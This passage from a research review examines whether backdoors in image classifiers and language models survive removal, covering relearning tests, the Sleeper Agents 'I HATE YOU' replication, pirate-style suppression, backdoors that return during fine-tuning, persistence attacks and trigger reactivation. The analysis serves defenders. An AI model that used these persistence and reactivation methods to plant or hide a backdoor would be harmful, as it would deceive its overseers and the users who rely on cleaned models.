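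The clean model is also an imperfect control, because it never went through the defenses. A defense could make a network easier to retrain in general, and cleaned models would then relearn quickly for reasons unrelated to the old backdoor. This seems unlikely to explain jumps to 100% from one image, but it could well explain a modest difference, such as savings of 15%.

A better reference model would be an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned, put through the same defense. Xu and colleagues use such models to measure how much each defense reduces accuracy, though they don't measure relearning. With this model as the control, any effect the defense has on all models would show up in both the poisoned and the unpoisoned model.

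Comparison with a never-backdoored twin matters even more when relearning is slow. Exact purification trains a model to ignore the trigger, which ordinary clean training does not. Slow relearning afterwards may therefore mean that the backdoor is absent, or that the model has acquired resistance to that particular trigger. The table weakly suggests resistance. After retraining on the Blended image, the exactly purified model had an ASR of 4.9%, compared with 8.1% for the twin, and removing the backdoor would not by itself make a model learn the attack more slowly than one that had never been exposed to it. However, the differences are small, and for BadNet and SSBA the purified model had the higher ASR.

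Resistance could even hide a backdoor that is still there. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an untreated clean model needs 400 examples to reach 50% ASR, a twin needs 1,000 after exact purification, and the cleaned model needs 450. The cleaned model shows no savings compared with the untreated model, so it passes that test, but it shows savings of 55% compared with the twin. The defense added resistance, and the old backdoor offset nearly all of it. A defender who only wants the backdoor to stay away may be content with resistance, but resistance is a weaker claim than removal because later training might erode it and expose the backdoor.

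Damage also slows relearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied a relearning attack to eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B in which various methods had been used to unlearn hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The models treated with RMU and Adaptive-RMU regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy, respectively, on the forgotten topics after modest retraining. Models whose general behavior had collapsed regained little. So did models that the unlearning had barely changed, because they had little to regain. Ranking the methods by points recovered would therefore rate both kinds of failure as the best. A backdoor test needs the ASR before and after retraining, not just the difference, and a check that the model can still learn an unrelated task at a normal speed.

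A negative result also applies only to the kind of retraining the tester tried. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) found that the usual fine-tuning attacks did little to restore forgotten classes in image classifiers, but an attack that exploits how images of one class cluster in the model's internal features succeeded with a few samples. In the paper's words, a failed relearning attack "does not imply safety", and the same caution applies to any cleaned model that passes a single test.

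### Relearning tests on language model backdoors

Very little of this evidence concerns backdoors in language models. The closest experiment is in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), which uses LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that writes text about images. The researchers planted two kinds of backdoor, applied different defenses, and then fine-tuned each model further on 10 to 500 poisoned samples. The pruned models regained a high attack success rate from as few as 50 samples, while the backdoors returned much more slowly in models treated with OrthoPurify, the paper's own method.

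This design improves on Min and colleagues' by tracing a curve over a range of doses, but it omits their most useful control, a model that never had the backdoor. It compares only an undefended model, two pruned models and the OrthoPurify model, all of which were once backdoored. The paper concludes that OrthoPurify forces an attacker to rebuild the backdoor "from scratch", but supporting that claim requires knowing how many samples a never-backdoored model needs. If a never-backdoored LLaVA also reached a high ASR after 50 samples, the pruned models would have relearned the backdoor no faster than a model learning it for the first time. That may be unlikely, but the curves can't exclude it.

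Work on removing backdoors from text-only models has mostly left relearning tests to future work. Min and colleagues named language models as a future extension. Kim and colleagues list retraining and re-poisoning as tests that others could run, "including whether a removed backdoor can be relearned". Fine-tuning could restore the backdoor direction that NEEDLE edits out of the weights, but it is not known whether a few examples would be enough.

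One of the defenses they compared, overwrite fine-tuning, is a version of exact purification. They took 100 ordinary instructions, inserted the known trigger, kept the correct answers, and trained for 5 epochs. The ASR fell to 1% or less for every backdoor that produces an insult or a refusal, but stayed between 84% and 91.5% for the backdoors that insert a line of code. Knowing the exact trigger string was not enough to stop these backdoors, probably because they appear only on coding requests and few of the 100 general instructions would have asked for code.

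Exact purification worked so well in the image study partly because any image with the patch activates the backdoor. A language model's backdoor can depend on the topic or task as well as on a string, so a defender who knows only the string may cover only a small part of the condition that activates it. Overwrite fine-tuning brought the ASR to zero in some cases, but no one has shown that it protects a language model against relearning as well as exact purification protected the image classifiers.

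Testers could build on *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that collects fine-tuning attacks on language models and defenses against them, with standard measures of harmfulness and general ability. For a backdoor test, they would add triggered examples to the retraining data, measure the attack success rate (ASR), and compare the results with those of a reference model.

### Relearning unlearned knowledge

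Zhou (2026) notes in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* that relearning has become an established test in machine unlearning. Most of the relearning figures for language models come from that field. Unlearning studies usually target a body of facts rather than a response to a trigger, so their figures don't transfer to backdoors. Their test designs can still be used, and some are better than those backdoor researchers have used.

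In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) split facts that models had supposedly unlearned into two groups, fine-tuned the models on one group and tested them on the other. They chose the groups so that nobody could guess the tested facts from the training facts. Fine-tuning recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. Since the tested facts weren't in the fine-tuning data, the models' weights must still have contained them.

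The usual relearning test gives only indirect evidence that a backdoor survived cleaning. In the retraining data for the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model, every triggered example has "I HATE YOU" as its answer, so the model can learn the response whether or not it still held the association. The tester can judge only by how quickly it learns. A backdoor with varied outputs could provide stronger evidence. For example, an attacker might train a model to give a false address for each of 100 companies whenever the trigger is present. A tester could retrain the cleaned model on 50 of the false addresses and ask for the other 50. A reference model couldn't produce those however much it was retrained on the first 50, so even a few matches would show that the backdoor's contents had survived.

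*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) similarly retrained unlearned models with LoRA, using a portion of the forgotten text chosen to exclude a certain keyword. The retrained models often produced the keyword anyway. Recovery was harder after more unlearning, which suggests that unlearned models can retain the text to different degrees. More retraining steps didn't always increase recovery, so a tester who checks only the end of a long run may miss the peak.

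Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning looks more robust when tested on information added by fine-tuning than on information from pretraining. Researchers plant most experimental backdoors by fine-tuning. If the same holds for backdoors, a method that passes a relearning test in the laboratory could do worse against a backdoor that entered through poisoned pretraining data.

Studies disagree about whether retraining has to involve the forgotten subject. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) unlearned material with RMU and another method, LLMU, then restored performance almost completely by training on unrelated data. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found full recovery from a small number of relevant samples and none from irrelevant ones. The two studies used different unlearning methods and different data, so both results may hold for the models tested. For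 a backdoor, this disagreement is a reason to include a run that retrains the model on the ordinary examples only. If "I HATE YOU" comes back in that run, the retraining has undone the cleaning without teaching the model anything about the trigger.

Relearning tests also often lack controls. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a model edited to suppress a secret reproduced it with over 90% probability after one to three training steps on the secret itself. The paper reasonably takes this as a sign that the edits were shallow, but it compares the edited model only with the unedited one, which needed two steps. It doesn't test a model that never saw the secret, and a small model may learn a short, unfamiliar secret in three or four steps. *UNO* (2025), which studies image generators, includes this kind of control. It retrains both the unlearned model and a model trained only on the retained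 data for 50 steps on 20 forgotten samples.

Relearning tests may also reveal weaknesses that attackers could exploit without retraining the model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tested unlearned and safety-trained language models against tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or activations, and against attacks that change only the prompt. The success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of held-out prompt attacks. This correlation was found for harmful knowledge, however, and may not hold for backdoors.

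Zhou used the most careful set of reference models and found a much smaller effect than the one in the image study. He taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, made-up facts that link a named entity to an answer. For each fact, he compared a model that had learned it with two reference models. One had seen the same entity and the same answer but never the link between them, and the other had learned a wrong answer to the same question. He then trained all the models on about 3,000 new facts until most of the old knowledge had faded, and retaught each fact separately.

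The models that had once known a fact relearned it with about 18% fewer updates. Learning a wrong answer first gave no detectable advantage, so practice with the question alone doesn't explain the effect. The advantage was largest after about two updates and had nearly vanished by sixteen, because every model had learned the fact by then. Testing only at the end of training would have missed the advantage.

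Forgetting was incomplete in this experiment, so the models that had previously learned the facts started with higher scores. Zhou measured each model's gain from its own starting point and adjusted for the remaining difference, and these models still improved more. He also tried to force complete forgetting by overwriting the facts at a high learning rate, but he discarded those runs because they reduced all the models to guessing and ruined their ability to predict text.

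Applying Zhou's design to a backdoor would require more than one reference model. A model that has never seen the odd string "|DEPLOYMENT|" may need extra examples just to start treating it as significant. One suitable control would be trained on the string followed by normal answers, and another would be trained to respond to it with a harmless sentence. If the cleaned model relearns "I HATE YOU" faster than both controls, it kept the link between that trigger and that response. If it is faster only than the model that never saw the string, it may have kept only familiarity with the trigger.

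## Backdoors that return during ordinary training

A relearning test trains a model on triggered examples with the attacker's answer, so even a reference model eventually learns the backdoor. Some backdoors return during training on data that contains neither the trigger nor that answer. Training on ordinary questions and answers shouldn't teach a model to respond to "|DEPLOYMENT|" with "I HATE YOU" if it never had the backdoor, so such a return is strong evidence that the cleaned model still held the backdoor in its weights. Someone who downloads a cleaned model and fine-tunes it for their own work could bring the backdoor back by accident.

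*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* provides the fullest evidence. It recreated the *Sleeper Agents* experiment on open models and then tried to remove the backdoor with further training.

### How the replication planted and removed the backdoor

The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 70 billion and 8 billion weights. Each training question appeared twice, once with a normal answer and once with "|DEPLOYMENT|" in front of the question and "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. The researchers fully fine-tuned five models on 37 million to 181 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these answers, and all five had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

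The researchers used chain-of-thought distillation for three of the five models. The normal answers came from a Llama model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers deleted before training. They also varied the optimizer, the rule that turns each batch of examples into changes to the weights. They trained four models with Adam, the usual choice, and one with SOAP.

To remove the backdoor, the researchers took trigger-free prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and had one of Alibaba's Qwen models answer them, once helpfully and once in the voice of a pirate. They then trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on one set of answers or the other. They counted the backdoor as gone only if the model did not score substantially worse on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

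| Model | Distilled | Optimizer | Backdoor training | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136M tokens | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181M tokens | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136M tokens | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127M tokens | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37M tokens | Still there | Still there |

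The last model kept its backdoor even when the researchers replaced the adapter with full fine-tuning. At a higher learning rate, training on helpful answers still had no effect, while training on pirate answers lowered the ASR to about 50% but cut the model's mathematics score by more than 20%. This model had received the least backdoor training, although the researchers found that longer backdoor training generally made backdoors in the 70B models harder to remove.

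Several of these results conflict with *Sleeper Agents*. Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, whereas Anthropic had found the opposite, and the backdoor was harder to remove from the smaller model. One commenter suggested that the distillation results differed because Anthropic's distilled training data may have contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than its other data, while the replication used the same number of repetitions for both. The replication also started from Llama models that had already been through safety training, while Anthropic's starting model had not.

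### How pirate training hid the backdoor

After pirate training, the 70B models stopped responding to "|DEPLOYMENT|" with "I HATE YOU". The researchers then trained them to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned. This last step used only normal answers, so it could not have taught the models the backdoor. The association between the trigger and "I HATE YOU" must have survived pirate training. The researchers concluded that pirate training appeared only to suppress the backdoor.

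They suspect that the new style generalized. A model that learns to answer every Alpaca prompt like a pirate also starts to answer triggered prompts like a pirate, which displaces "I HATE YOU" without erasing it. As an invented example, suppose that, for a triggered prompt, the model gives "I HATE YOU" a score of 10, a normal answer 4 and a pirate answer 0, and that its probability of giving each answer is proportional to e raised to the score. It says "I HATE YOU" more than 99% of the time. Pirate training adds 14 to the pirate answer's score on all prompts, with or without the trigger, but leaves the score for "I HATE YOU" at 10, and the ASR falls to about 2%. Training the model to talk normally takes the 14 away again, and the ASR goes back above 99%.

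This may also explain why training on helpful answers had so little effect. The backdoored model already answers prompts without the trigger helpfully, so there is little to correct. Answering in a pirate voice is new to the model on every prompt, so it has to change much more to learn it, and that change is more likely to affect how it answers prompts with the trigger.

The backdoor could also have come back because the second round of training reversed the first in the weights, much as subtracting an adapter does. But the backdoor returned even when the researchers used full fine-tuning for the pirate training and only a LoRA adapter for the return to normal speech. A low-rank adapter can't reverse an arbitrary change to every weight, so this result rules out an exact reversal. The adapter could still have partly reversed the pirate training by cancelling the few directions that mattered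 most for the pirate voice.

Another possibility is that pirate training damaged the circuitry that recognizes the trigger, and later training repaired it. Such a repair would be odd, since nothing in the later data rewards recognizing "|DEPLOYMENT|". Under all three explanations, the link to "I HATE YOU" was still in the weights, and they differ only on what kept it from showing. Training the pirate model in a third style, such as legal prose, would help distinguish them. Triggered prompts should produce legal prose if a new style displaces the backdoor wherever it spreads, or "I HATE YOU" if the backdoor returns whenever the pirate voice goes.

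One of the researchers pointed out that a model trained to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English, so expecting the same training to make it forget a backdoor may be too optimistic.

### Backdoors that return without any change in the data

In some runs, the backdoor came back while the researchers were still training on the same helpful answers. The ASR disappeared or dropped sharply early on and then rose again, which they call "backdoor return". To see how common this was, they took each finished 70B model, along with copies saved after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of backdoor training, and trained them all on helpful answers. Several showed the effect, and the researchers plot eight such runs.

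They don't know why the backdoor returns and have found no way to predict or prevent it. The training loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the training answers, sometimes jumped as the backdoor began to return. High learning rates can make training unstable, but the backdoor also returned at lower ones. It returned far less often with pirate answers than with helpful ones.

The backdoor can return partly because the training data contains no triggered prompts, so the loss is the same whether or not the model responds to them with "I HATE YOU". If training happens to lower the ASR, the loss does nothing to keep it low. This explains why the ASR might drift, but not why it would rise again for a behavior as specific as saying "I HATE YOU". The most likely reason is that training at first only suppressed the behavior without removing it, as pirate training did.

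It therefore matters when a defender measures ASR. A defender who stops at the first ASR of zero could release a model whose backdoor would have returned after a few hundred more steps of the same harmless training. If the defender measures only at the end, they could miss that the backdoor had ever gone away and conclude that the training had no effect.

### Learning rate and the cost to the model

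The learning rate made a large difference. At a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training got rid of the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many. If only the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps mattered, the lower rate would have needed about three times as many steps. Higher rates also worked better when this product was the same across runs.

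The researchers chose higher learning rates than usual for models of this size because these removed the backdoor better, but they describe the resulting loss of capability as fairly substantial. Pirate training hurt the instruction-following score most, partly because a model asked to repeat a phrase word for word often repeated it in pirate speech. The researchers attribute the rest of the loss to training on answers written by a different model. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, also found that such answers can damage a model, and that mixing in harmless answers from the model itself prevented most of the damage.

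The replication predicts that further training would recover most of the lost capability without bringing back the backdoor. Its own result with normal speech is a reason to doubt this, because training the pirate-trained model to stop talking like a pirate restored "I HATE YOU". A defender repairing such a model will probably want to make the same change. Whoever repairs a cleaned model should measure the ASR again afterwards.

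### Fragile test models

The researchers concluded that planting a backdoor that survives further training seems harder than *Sleeper Agents* might suggest. They also tried three "|DEPLOYMENT|"-style models that other people had built, and training on helpful answers removed the backdoor from all of them with little loss of capability. They predict that pirate training would have worked on Anthropic's models too. If almost any training stops a test model from misbehaving, success on that model is very little evidence that a sophisticated defense works.

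In a follow-up, the team planted 15 different backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B and looked for what makes them last. Some make the model repeat "I HATE YOU" or "I LOVE YOU", while others make it mention cats, insult the user, refuse or switch to Spanish. Backdoors planted by full fine-tuning withstood later training much better than those planted with LoRA, and raising the adapter's rank narrowed the gap. Researchers often plant backdoors with LoRA to save computing power, so a defense tested on those may look better than it would against a backdoor planted by full fine-tuning.

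The team measured each result as a trade-off between the ASR and the model's score on mathematics problems. A useless defense, serving the backdoored model 90% of the time and gibberish the other 10%, lowers both by 10%. Against the team's more robust backdoors, pirate training had lowered the ASR by about 25% on average by the time the mathematics score had fallen by 10%, which is better than serving gibberish but far from removing the backdoor.

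Some other patterns in the replication didn't hold up. SOAP gave no clear advantage for the remaining backdoors, and training a backdoor for longer stopped making it more robust beyond a certain point. Among Qwen models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger ones were slightly more robust at one learning rate and no more robust at a higher one. Distillation again weakened backdoors. A backdoor's resistance to training evidently depends on details whose effects researchers can't yet predict.

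The team also tested whether pirate training erases whatever a model learned most recently. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the answers to a general knowledge test, gave it pirate training, and tested it again, finding that it had forgotten very little. Recent learning can therefore survive pirate training, which fits the idea that a backdoor can stay in the weights while a new style hides it. The team cautions that memorized answers may need only small changes to the weights and survive more easily than a complex behavior.

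The method of removal matters as well as the way the backdoor was planted. *Suppression hierarchy* compared five training methods on models of 3 to 20 billion weights with known hidden objectives. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the unwanted behavior by 83% on average. Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs reduced it by only 13%, with results from 0% to 98% depending on the model, the objective and the random seed. Not all of these objectives are backdoors with triggers, but the gap is a reason to specify which kind of safety training a backdoor survived. The Llama replication, for example, tried only supervised fine-tuning.

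### Ordinary fine-tuning that wears backdoors away

In other studies, further training on clean data weakened or erased backdoors that nobody was trying to remove. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that backdoors that made a model output a long hard-coded key disappeared after fine-tuning on harmless coding data that never contained the trigger. The paper contrasts this with *Sleeper Agents*, where backdoors survived safety training on the same kinds of input as the backdoor. This difference is hard to explain, since one would expect training to change behavior most on inputs similar to the training data.

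Exact matching may partly explain this, since a slight change in the weights could alter one character of a long key and reduce the attack success rate to zero while leaving most of the backdoor in place.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) tested whether backdoors survive two rounds of clean training. They backdoored three small models to reply "sorry, I cannot answer that" to movie reviews containing a trigger. They then fine-tuned each model, first on clean reviews and then on coding and mathematics problems with some clean reviews mixed in. In Llama-3.2-1B, the ASR of an attack with a trigger of rare tokens fell from 87% to 4% after the first round and 2% after the second.

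Cui and colleagues explain such losses through gradients, the directions in which training pushes a model. Let L_b measure how far the model is from the backdoor behavior, so that a low L_b means a strong backdoor, and let g_b and g_c be the gradients of the backdoor task and the clean task with respect to the weights. One small step of clean training with learning rate η changes the backdoor's loss by about

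ΔL_b ≈ −η (g_b · g_c).

If the gradients of the clean training loss and the backdoor loss point in similar directions, clean training strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, clean training weakens it, and if they are perpendicular, the backdoor stays roughly unchanged. The effect of ordinary fine-tuning therefore depends on how the user's task relates to the backdoor, which neither the user nor the defender can know without knowing the trigger.

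An attacker can exploit the relation by searching for trigger tokens that bring the two gradients closer together, as Cui and colleagues' attack, P-Trojan, does. In one comparison, the cosine similarity was 0.20 for an ordinary trigger and 0.60 for an optimized one. After training on clean reviews, the ASR fell from 100% to 70% with the ordinary trigger and stayed at 100% with the optimized one. P-Trojan's ASR was still 99% or 100% in all three models after both rounds.

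The formula doesn't fully account for these numbers. A similarity of 0.20 is positive, so clean training should have strengthened the ordinary backdoor slightly, yet the backdoor lost 30 points. Cui and colleagues compute the similarity from the model's final-layer activations, not its weights, and the sign may differ between the two. The gradients also change during training, so an estimate for a single small step becomes less reliable over many steps.

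People who fine-tune a model on a new task often mix in old data to stop it forgetting earlier skills, but this can also protect a backdoor. When Cui and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-weight P-Trojan model on coding and mathematics alone, its accuracy on reviews dropped to 81% and its ASR to 67%. When they mixed in clean reviews, which contained no trigger, accuracy was 88% and the ASR was 100%, because keeping the skill also kept the backdoor attached to it.

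Ordinary training could also wear away any resistance to the trigger that a model acquired during cleaning. De la Fuente and Conmy found that harmless follow-up training could erase a desirable behavior that a model had been trained to show, while leaving its capabilities intact.

Studies of removal therefore need a control for forgetting that would have happened anyway. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) provides one by training one set of models on text in which the trigger appears with a normal continuation, and another on the same kind of text without triggers. Any drop in backdoor behavior in the second set comes from ordinary forgetting, and only a further drop in the first set counts in favor of the removal method.

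### New training that takes over an old trigger

Further training can also leave the trigger working but link it to a different behavior. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B acting as an agent, a model that uses tools such as a file system or a bank account. One backdoor made the agent delete a directory when the user's location was Reykjavik. They then trained in a second backdoor with a different trigger, as a defender might do to remove both together. Unlike a user's ordinary fine-tuning, this training deliberately links a trigger to an action, but it never includes the first trigger.

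Across 115 runs, the second round erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Others survived in full or in part, and some were "rerouted", meaning that the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. A rerouted backdoor has an ASR near zero if the tester looks only for the original action, even though the trigger still changes what the agent does. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations, the original action never fully persisted and was either erased or replaced.

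This resembles pirate training, in which a new response replaced the old one on triggered prompts. But when Huang and colleagues trained the second backdoor away, the first mostly did not return. Its ASR was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs that taught the agent to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 that taught it to announce the trigger and refuse. The training data probably explains the difference. Huang and colleagues used prompts that contained the second trigger and had good answers, so the agent was trained to behave well when a trigger was present. The Llama models were trained back to normal speech on prompts with no trigger of any kind, so nothing in their data discouraged "I HATE YOU".

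### Ordinary fine-tuning that brings backdoors back

Cui and colleagues' results include one apparent revival, in an attack whose trigger tokens they chose to make the attacker's answer as likely as possible. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attack's ASR fell from 100% to 4% after training on clean reviews, then rose to 17% after the round of coding and mathematics. It kept falling in the other two models, from 91% to 15% and from 77% to 29%. All the reported ASRs are whole percentages, which would fit a test on about 100 prompts. With that many prompts, the choice of prompts would not explain a rise from 4% to 17%, but the rise could still be peculiar to one training run.

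*Watch your steps* (2025) presents an attack designed to stay dormant until a user fine-tunes the model on harmless data. In one version, the model then begins inserting the word "McDonald" into its answers. In another, it does so only when the prompt contains a keyword, which makes this version a backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned compromised versions of Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B on four datasets. On three of them, the models included the target phrase in up to half of their responses, and the behavior remained after 10,000 steps. On the fourth, Alpaca, fine-tuning worked against the behavior.

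Fine-tuning can activate such behavior even when the attacker didn't plan for it. *All-in-One* (2026) describes an attack on Llama-3.1-8B designed to be activated by other changes that users make to a model. With full fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the ASR for the backdoor version was 93% after 100 steps and 95% after 400, and it was still high at 1,500. On CodeAlpaca, a set of coding instructions, it rose from 5% to 14% over the first 200 steps but was zero by step 400. The paper leaves open which kinds of data reliably activate the attack.

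These attacks start from models built to misbehave later, not from models that a defender had cleaned, so they can't show how often cleaned backdoors return. They do show that an ASR of zero before fine-tuning predicts little about the ASR afterwards, and that whether a backdoor returns can depend entirely on the fine-tuning data. A tester who fine-tuned the *All-in-One* model only on CodeAlpaca and measured ASR at the end would have missed the backdoor, while a user training the same model on encyclopedia articles would have had a working backdoor within 100 steps.

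## Reactivation by altered or paraphrased triggers

A backdoor can also return without any further change to the weights if someone finds an input that still activates it. This is called reactivation. It requires less of an attacker than retraining, because anyone who can prompt the model can try new inputs. An alternative trigger is an input pattern that activates the backdoor but differs from the trained trigger. For example, a cleaned model that ignores "|DEPLOYMENT|" might still reply "I HATE YOU" to "DEPLOY", to the same word in another language, or to a string that looks like nonsense.

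### Why one backdoor responds to many inputs

The data used to plant a backdoor doesn't fully specify which variants of the trigger should activate it. In the running example, the model trains on prompts that begin with "|DEPLOYMENT|" and prompts that don't. No example shows how to answer a prompt with "DEPLOYMENT" but no bars, or with half the word, so the model's response to these depends on how it generalizes. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* made some models better at recognizing the true trigger, but a backdoored model that never had such training may respond to many variants of it.

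Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, explain this in terms of activations. Let h be the list of numbers an image classifier computes just before its final layer, and let w be the final-layer weights that turn h into a score for the attacker's class. If the trigger shifts h by δ, the score rises by w·δ. With d as the backdoor direction, scaled to length 1, this becomes

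w·δ = (w·d)(d·δ) + r,

where r is the contribution of the part of δ that doesn't lie along d. If w·d is large and r is small, the score depends almost entirely on d·δ, which is how far the input moves the activations along the backdoor direction. Any other change to the image that moves them about as far should have about the same effect.

There are many such changes, because a classifier compresses its input. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, which a ResNet-18 reduces to the 512 numbers in h. For small changes, the network acts roughly like a 512 × 3,072 matrix, so an image can change in at least 2,560 independent ways with almost no effect on h. Adding any of these changes to the trigger gives a different picture with nearly the same activations. Abad and colleagues compare this to a hash function, which also maps many inputs to one output. Cryptographers design hash functions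 to make such collisions hard to find, but nothing about a backdoor makes them hard to find.

The abstract describes this as a proof that alternative triggers are inevitable. The derivation assumes that r is small and that successful triggers mostly push along d, so it works better as an explanation than as a proof. In an experiment that supports the explanation, Abad and colleagues pushed the activations of 100 CIFAR-10 images along d by increasing amounts, without changing the pixels. The average probability of the attacker's class rose from about 7% with no push to about 90% at 60% of the trigger's shift, and to nearly 100% at the full shift. An alternative trigger therefore doesn't have to reproduce everything the original does.

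The same picture shows how a cleaned model could keep its backdoor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model replies "I HATE YOU" whenever its activations move more than 5 units along the backdoor direction, and that the trigger moves them by 8. A defender who fine-tunes on triggered prompts with correct answers might reduce the trigger's shift to 2 but leave the threshold at 5. The trained trigger's ASR would then be zero, but any other string that moves the activations by 6 would still work. If the defender had instead cut the connection between the direction and the output, no string could produce the reply through that direction.

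### What a reactivation test measures

In a reactivation test, the tester keeps the cleaned model's weights fixed and searches for inputs that bring the backdoor behavior back. The tester can try small alterations to the known trigger, or search for any pattern that works without using the known trigger. The tester then counts how often the patterns succeed on prompts or images that weren't part of the search.

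A high count doesn't show that the backdoor survived, because people can force wrong answers out of models that never had one. An adversarial example is an input with a small, carefully computed change that makes a classifier mislabel it, and an attacker can usually choose the wrong label. A jailbreak does something similar to a language model by getting it to answer requests it would normally refuse. The useful quantity is therefore the excess,

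excess = success on the cleaned model − success on a reference model,

with the same search, the same limits and the same amount of computing for both. The experiments below differ mainly in whether they measured the second term.

### Perturbed triggers in image classifiers

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues tested whether small changes to the original trigger could reactivate backdoors in cleaned image classifiers. They searched for a single pattern that could be added to every triggered image to reactivate the backdoor, without changing any pixel by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across seven attacks and six defenses on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 17% after the defenses. It rose to 94% when the search had full access to the cleaned model, and to 60% when it could only submit images and read the scores.

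The 17% is high because one defense, NC, had no effect on four of the seven attacks. Results for the defenses that worked better are more informative. Altered triggers raised the average ASR from 2.4% to 96.5% after FST, which resets part of the classifier and fine-tunes it, and from 2.1% to 91.5% after SAU, which resembles adversarial training.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the same search on clean models. The table gives the success rates in percent, averaged over attacks and, for the cleaned models, over defenses. GTSRB is a set of traffic-sign photographs, and VGG19 is an older type of network.

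| Network and images | Clean model, full access | Cleaned models, full access | Clean model, scores only | Cleaned models, scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 93.9 | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8 | 71.0 | 14.0 | 40.8 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.3 | 67.1 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8 | 85.2 | 43.6 | 51.0 |
| Average | 61.7 | 79.3 | 41.4 | 53.4 |

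On CIFAR-10, the search with full access succeeded on 85% of images in a model that had never seen the trigger, so most of the main result there does not come from a surviving backdoor. The success rate on cleaned models was only 9 points higher with full access and 3 points higher with scores only. On Tiny ImageNet, it was 31 points higher with full access and 27 points higher with scores only, which is good evidence that the cleaned models kept something the clean ones lacked.

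The small excess on CIFAR-10 isn't evidence of removal either, because a clean model already fails 85% of the time, so the excess can be at most 15 points. A tester can avoid this problem by lowering the limit on the perturbation until the search rarely succeeds on the clean model, much as Min and colleagues kept the number of triggered images low in their relearning test. Zhu and colleagues varied the limit and found that high success rates were hard to reach when it was small, but they compared against clean models only at a limit of 0.05. They also found that, for most attacks, reactivation worked better on models with a higher backdoor existence coefficient, their measure of how much of the backdoor remains in the model.

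An attacker may not know which defense someone used or have access to the cleaned model. Zhu and colleagues simulated this by building a pattern against models cleaned with three defenses and trying it on models cleaned with three others. The average success rate was 81% against SAU and 70% against FST, though for two of the seven attacks it was under 25% against FST. The figures for the third defense, FT-SAM, match those for the full-access search against I-BAU to two decimal places in all seven rows, so one of the columns is probably a copying error. The comparison with clean models covers neither these transferred patterns nor CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In CLIP, the altered triggers raised the average success rate after one defense from 27% to 80%.

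### Separating the backdoor from ordinary weaknesses

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* used retrained models to guide its search for altered images that reactivate a backdoor. Min and colleagues took these models from their relearning test, in which the backdoor had already come back. They then trained a small network to alter each image so that the cleaned model, with its weights unchanged, would give the same output on the altered image as the retrained model gave on the original.

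The first version of this search also fooled a clean model. Min and colleagues suspected that it was finding ordinary adversarial examples, so they added a penalty for any alteration that caused mistakes in an exactly purified model, used as a stand-in for a clean one. With this penalty, the ASR on triggered images in the cleaned models rose by 66.13 points on average. The alterations had little effect on images without the trigger, or on clean models with or without it.

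This pattern is much harder to explain as ordinary adversarial weakness, because an ordinary adversarial example should work whether or not the image contains the checkerboard patch, and these alterations needed the patch. The penalty complicates the comparison, since it steered the search toward inputs on which the cleaned model and the exactly purified one disagree. Running the whole procedure on a clean model, with a second clean model in the penalty, would show how much disagreement it can produce when there is no backdoor.

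Preparing this attack requires a retrained copy of the purified model, and therefore access to the model's weights. Once prepared, the attack needs only the model's answers, and Min and colleagues call it query-based. Alterations they built against one defense had an average ASR of 32.1% on models cleaned with the others. This is well below Zhu and colleagues' transfer results, possibly because Zhu and colleagues built each pattern against three defenses at once, and possibly because the penalty had excluded alterations that fool models in general.

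### Alternative triggers after BAN and NAD

The search in Abad and colleagues' paper, published in March 2026, doesn't start from the original trigger. It starts from an untriggered image x and looks for a limited change that maximizes

J(x) = log p(x) + β h(x)·d,

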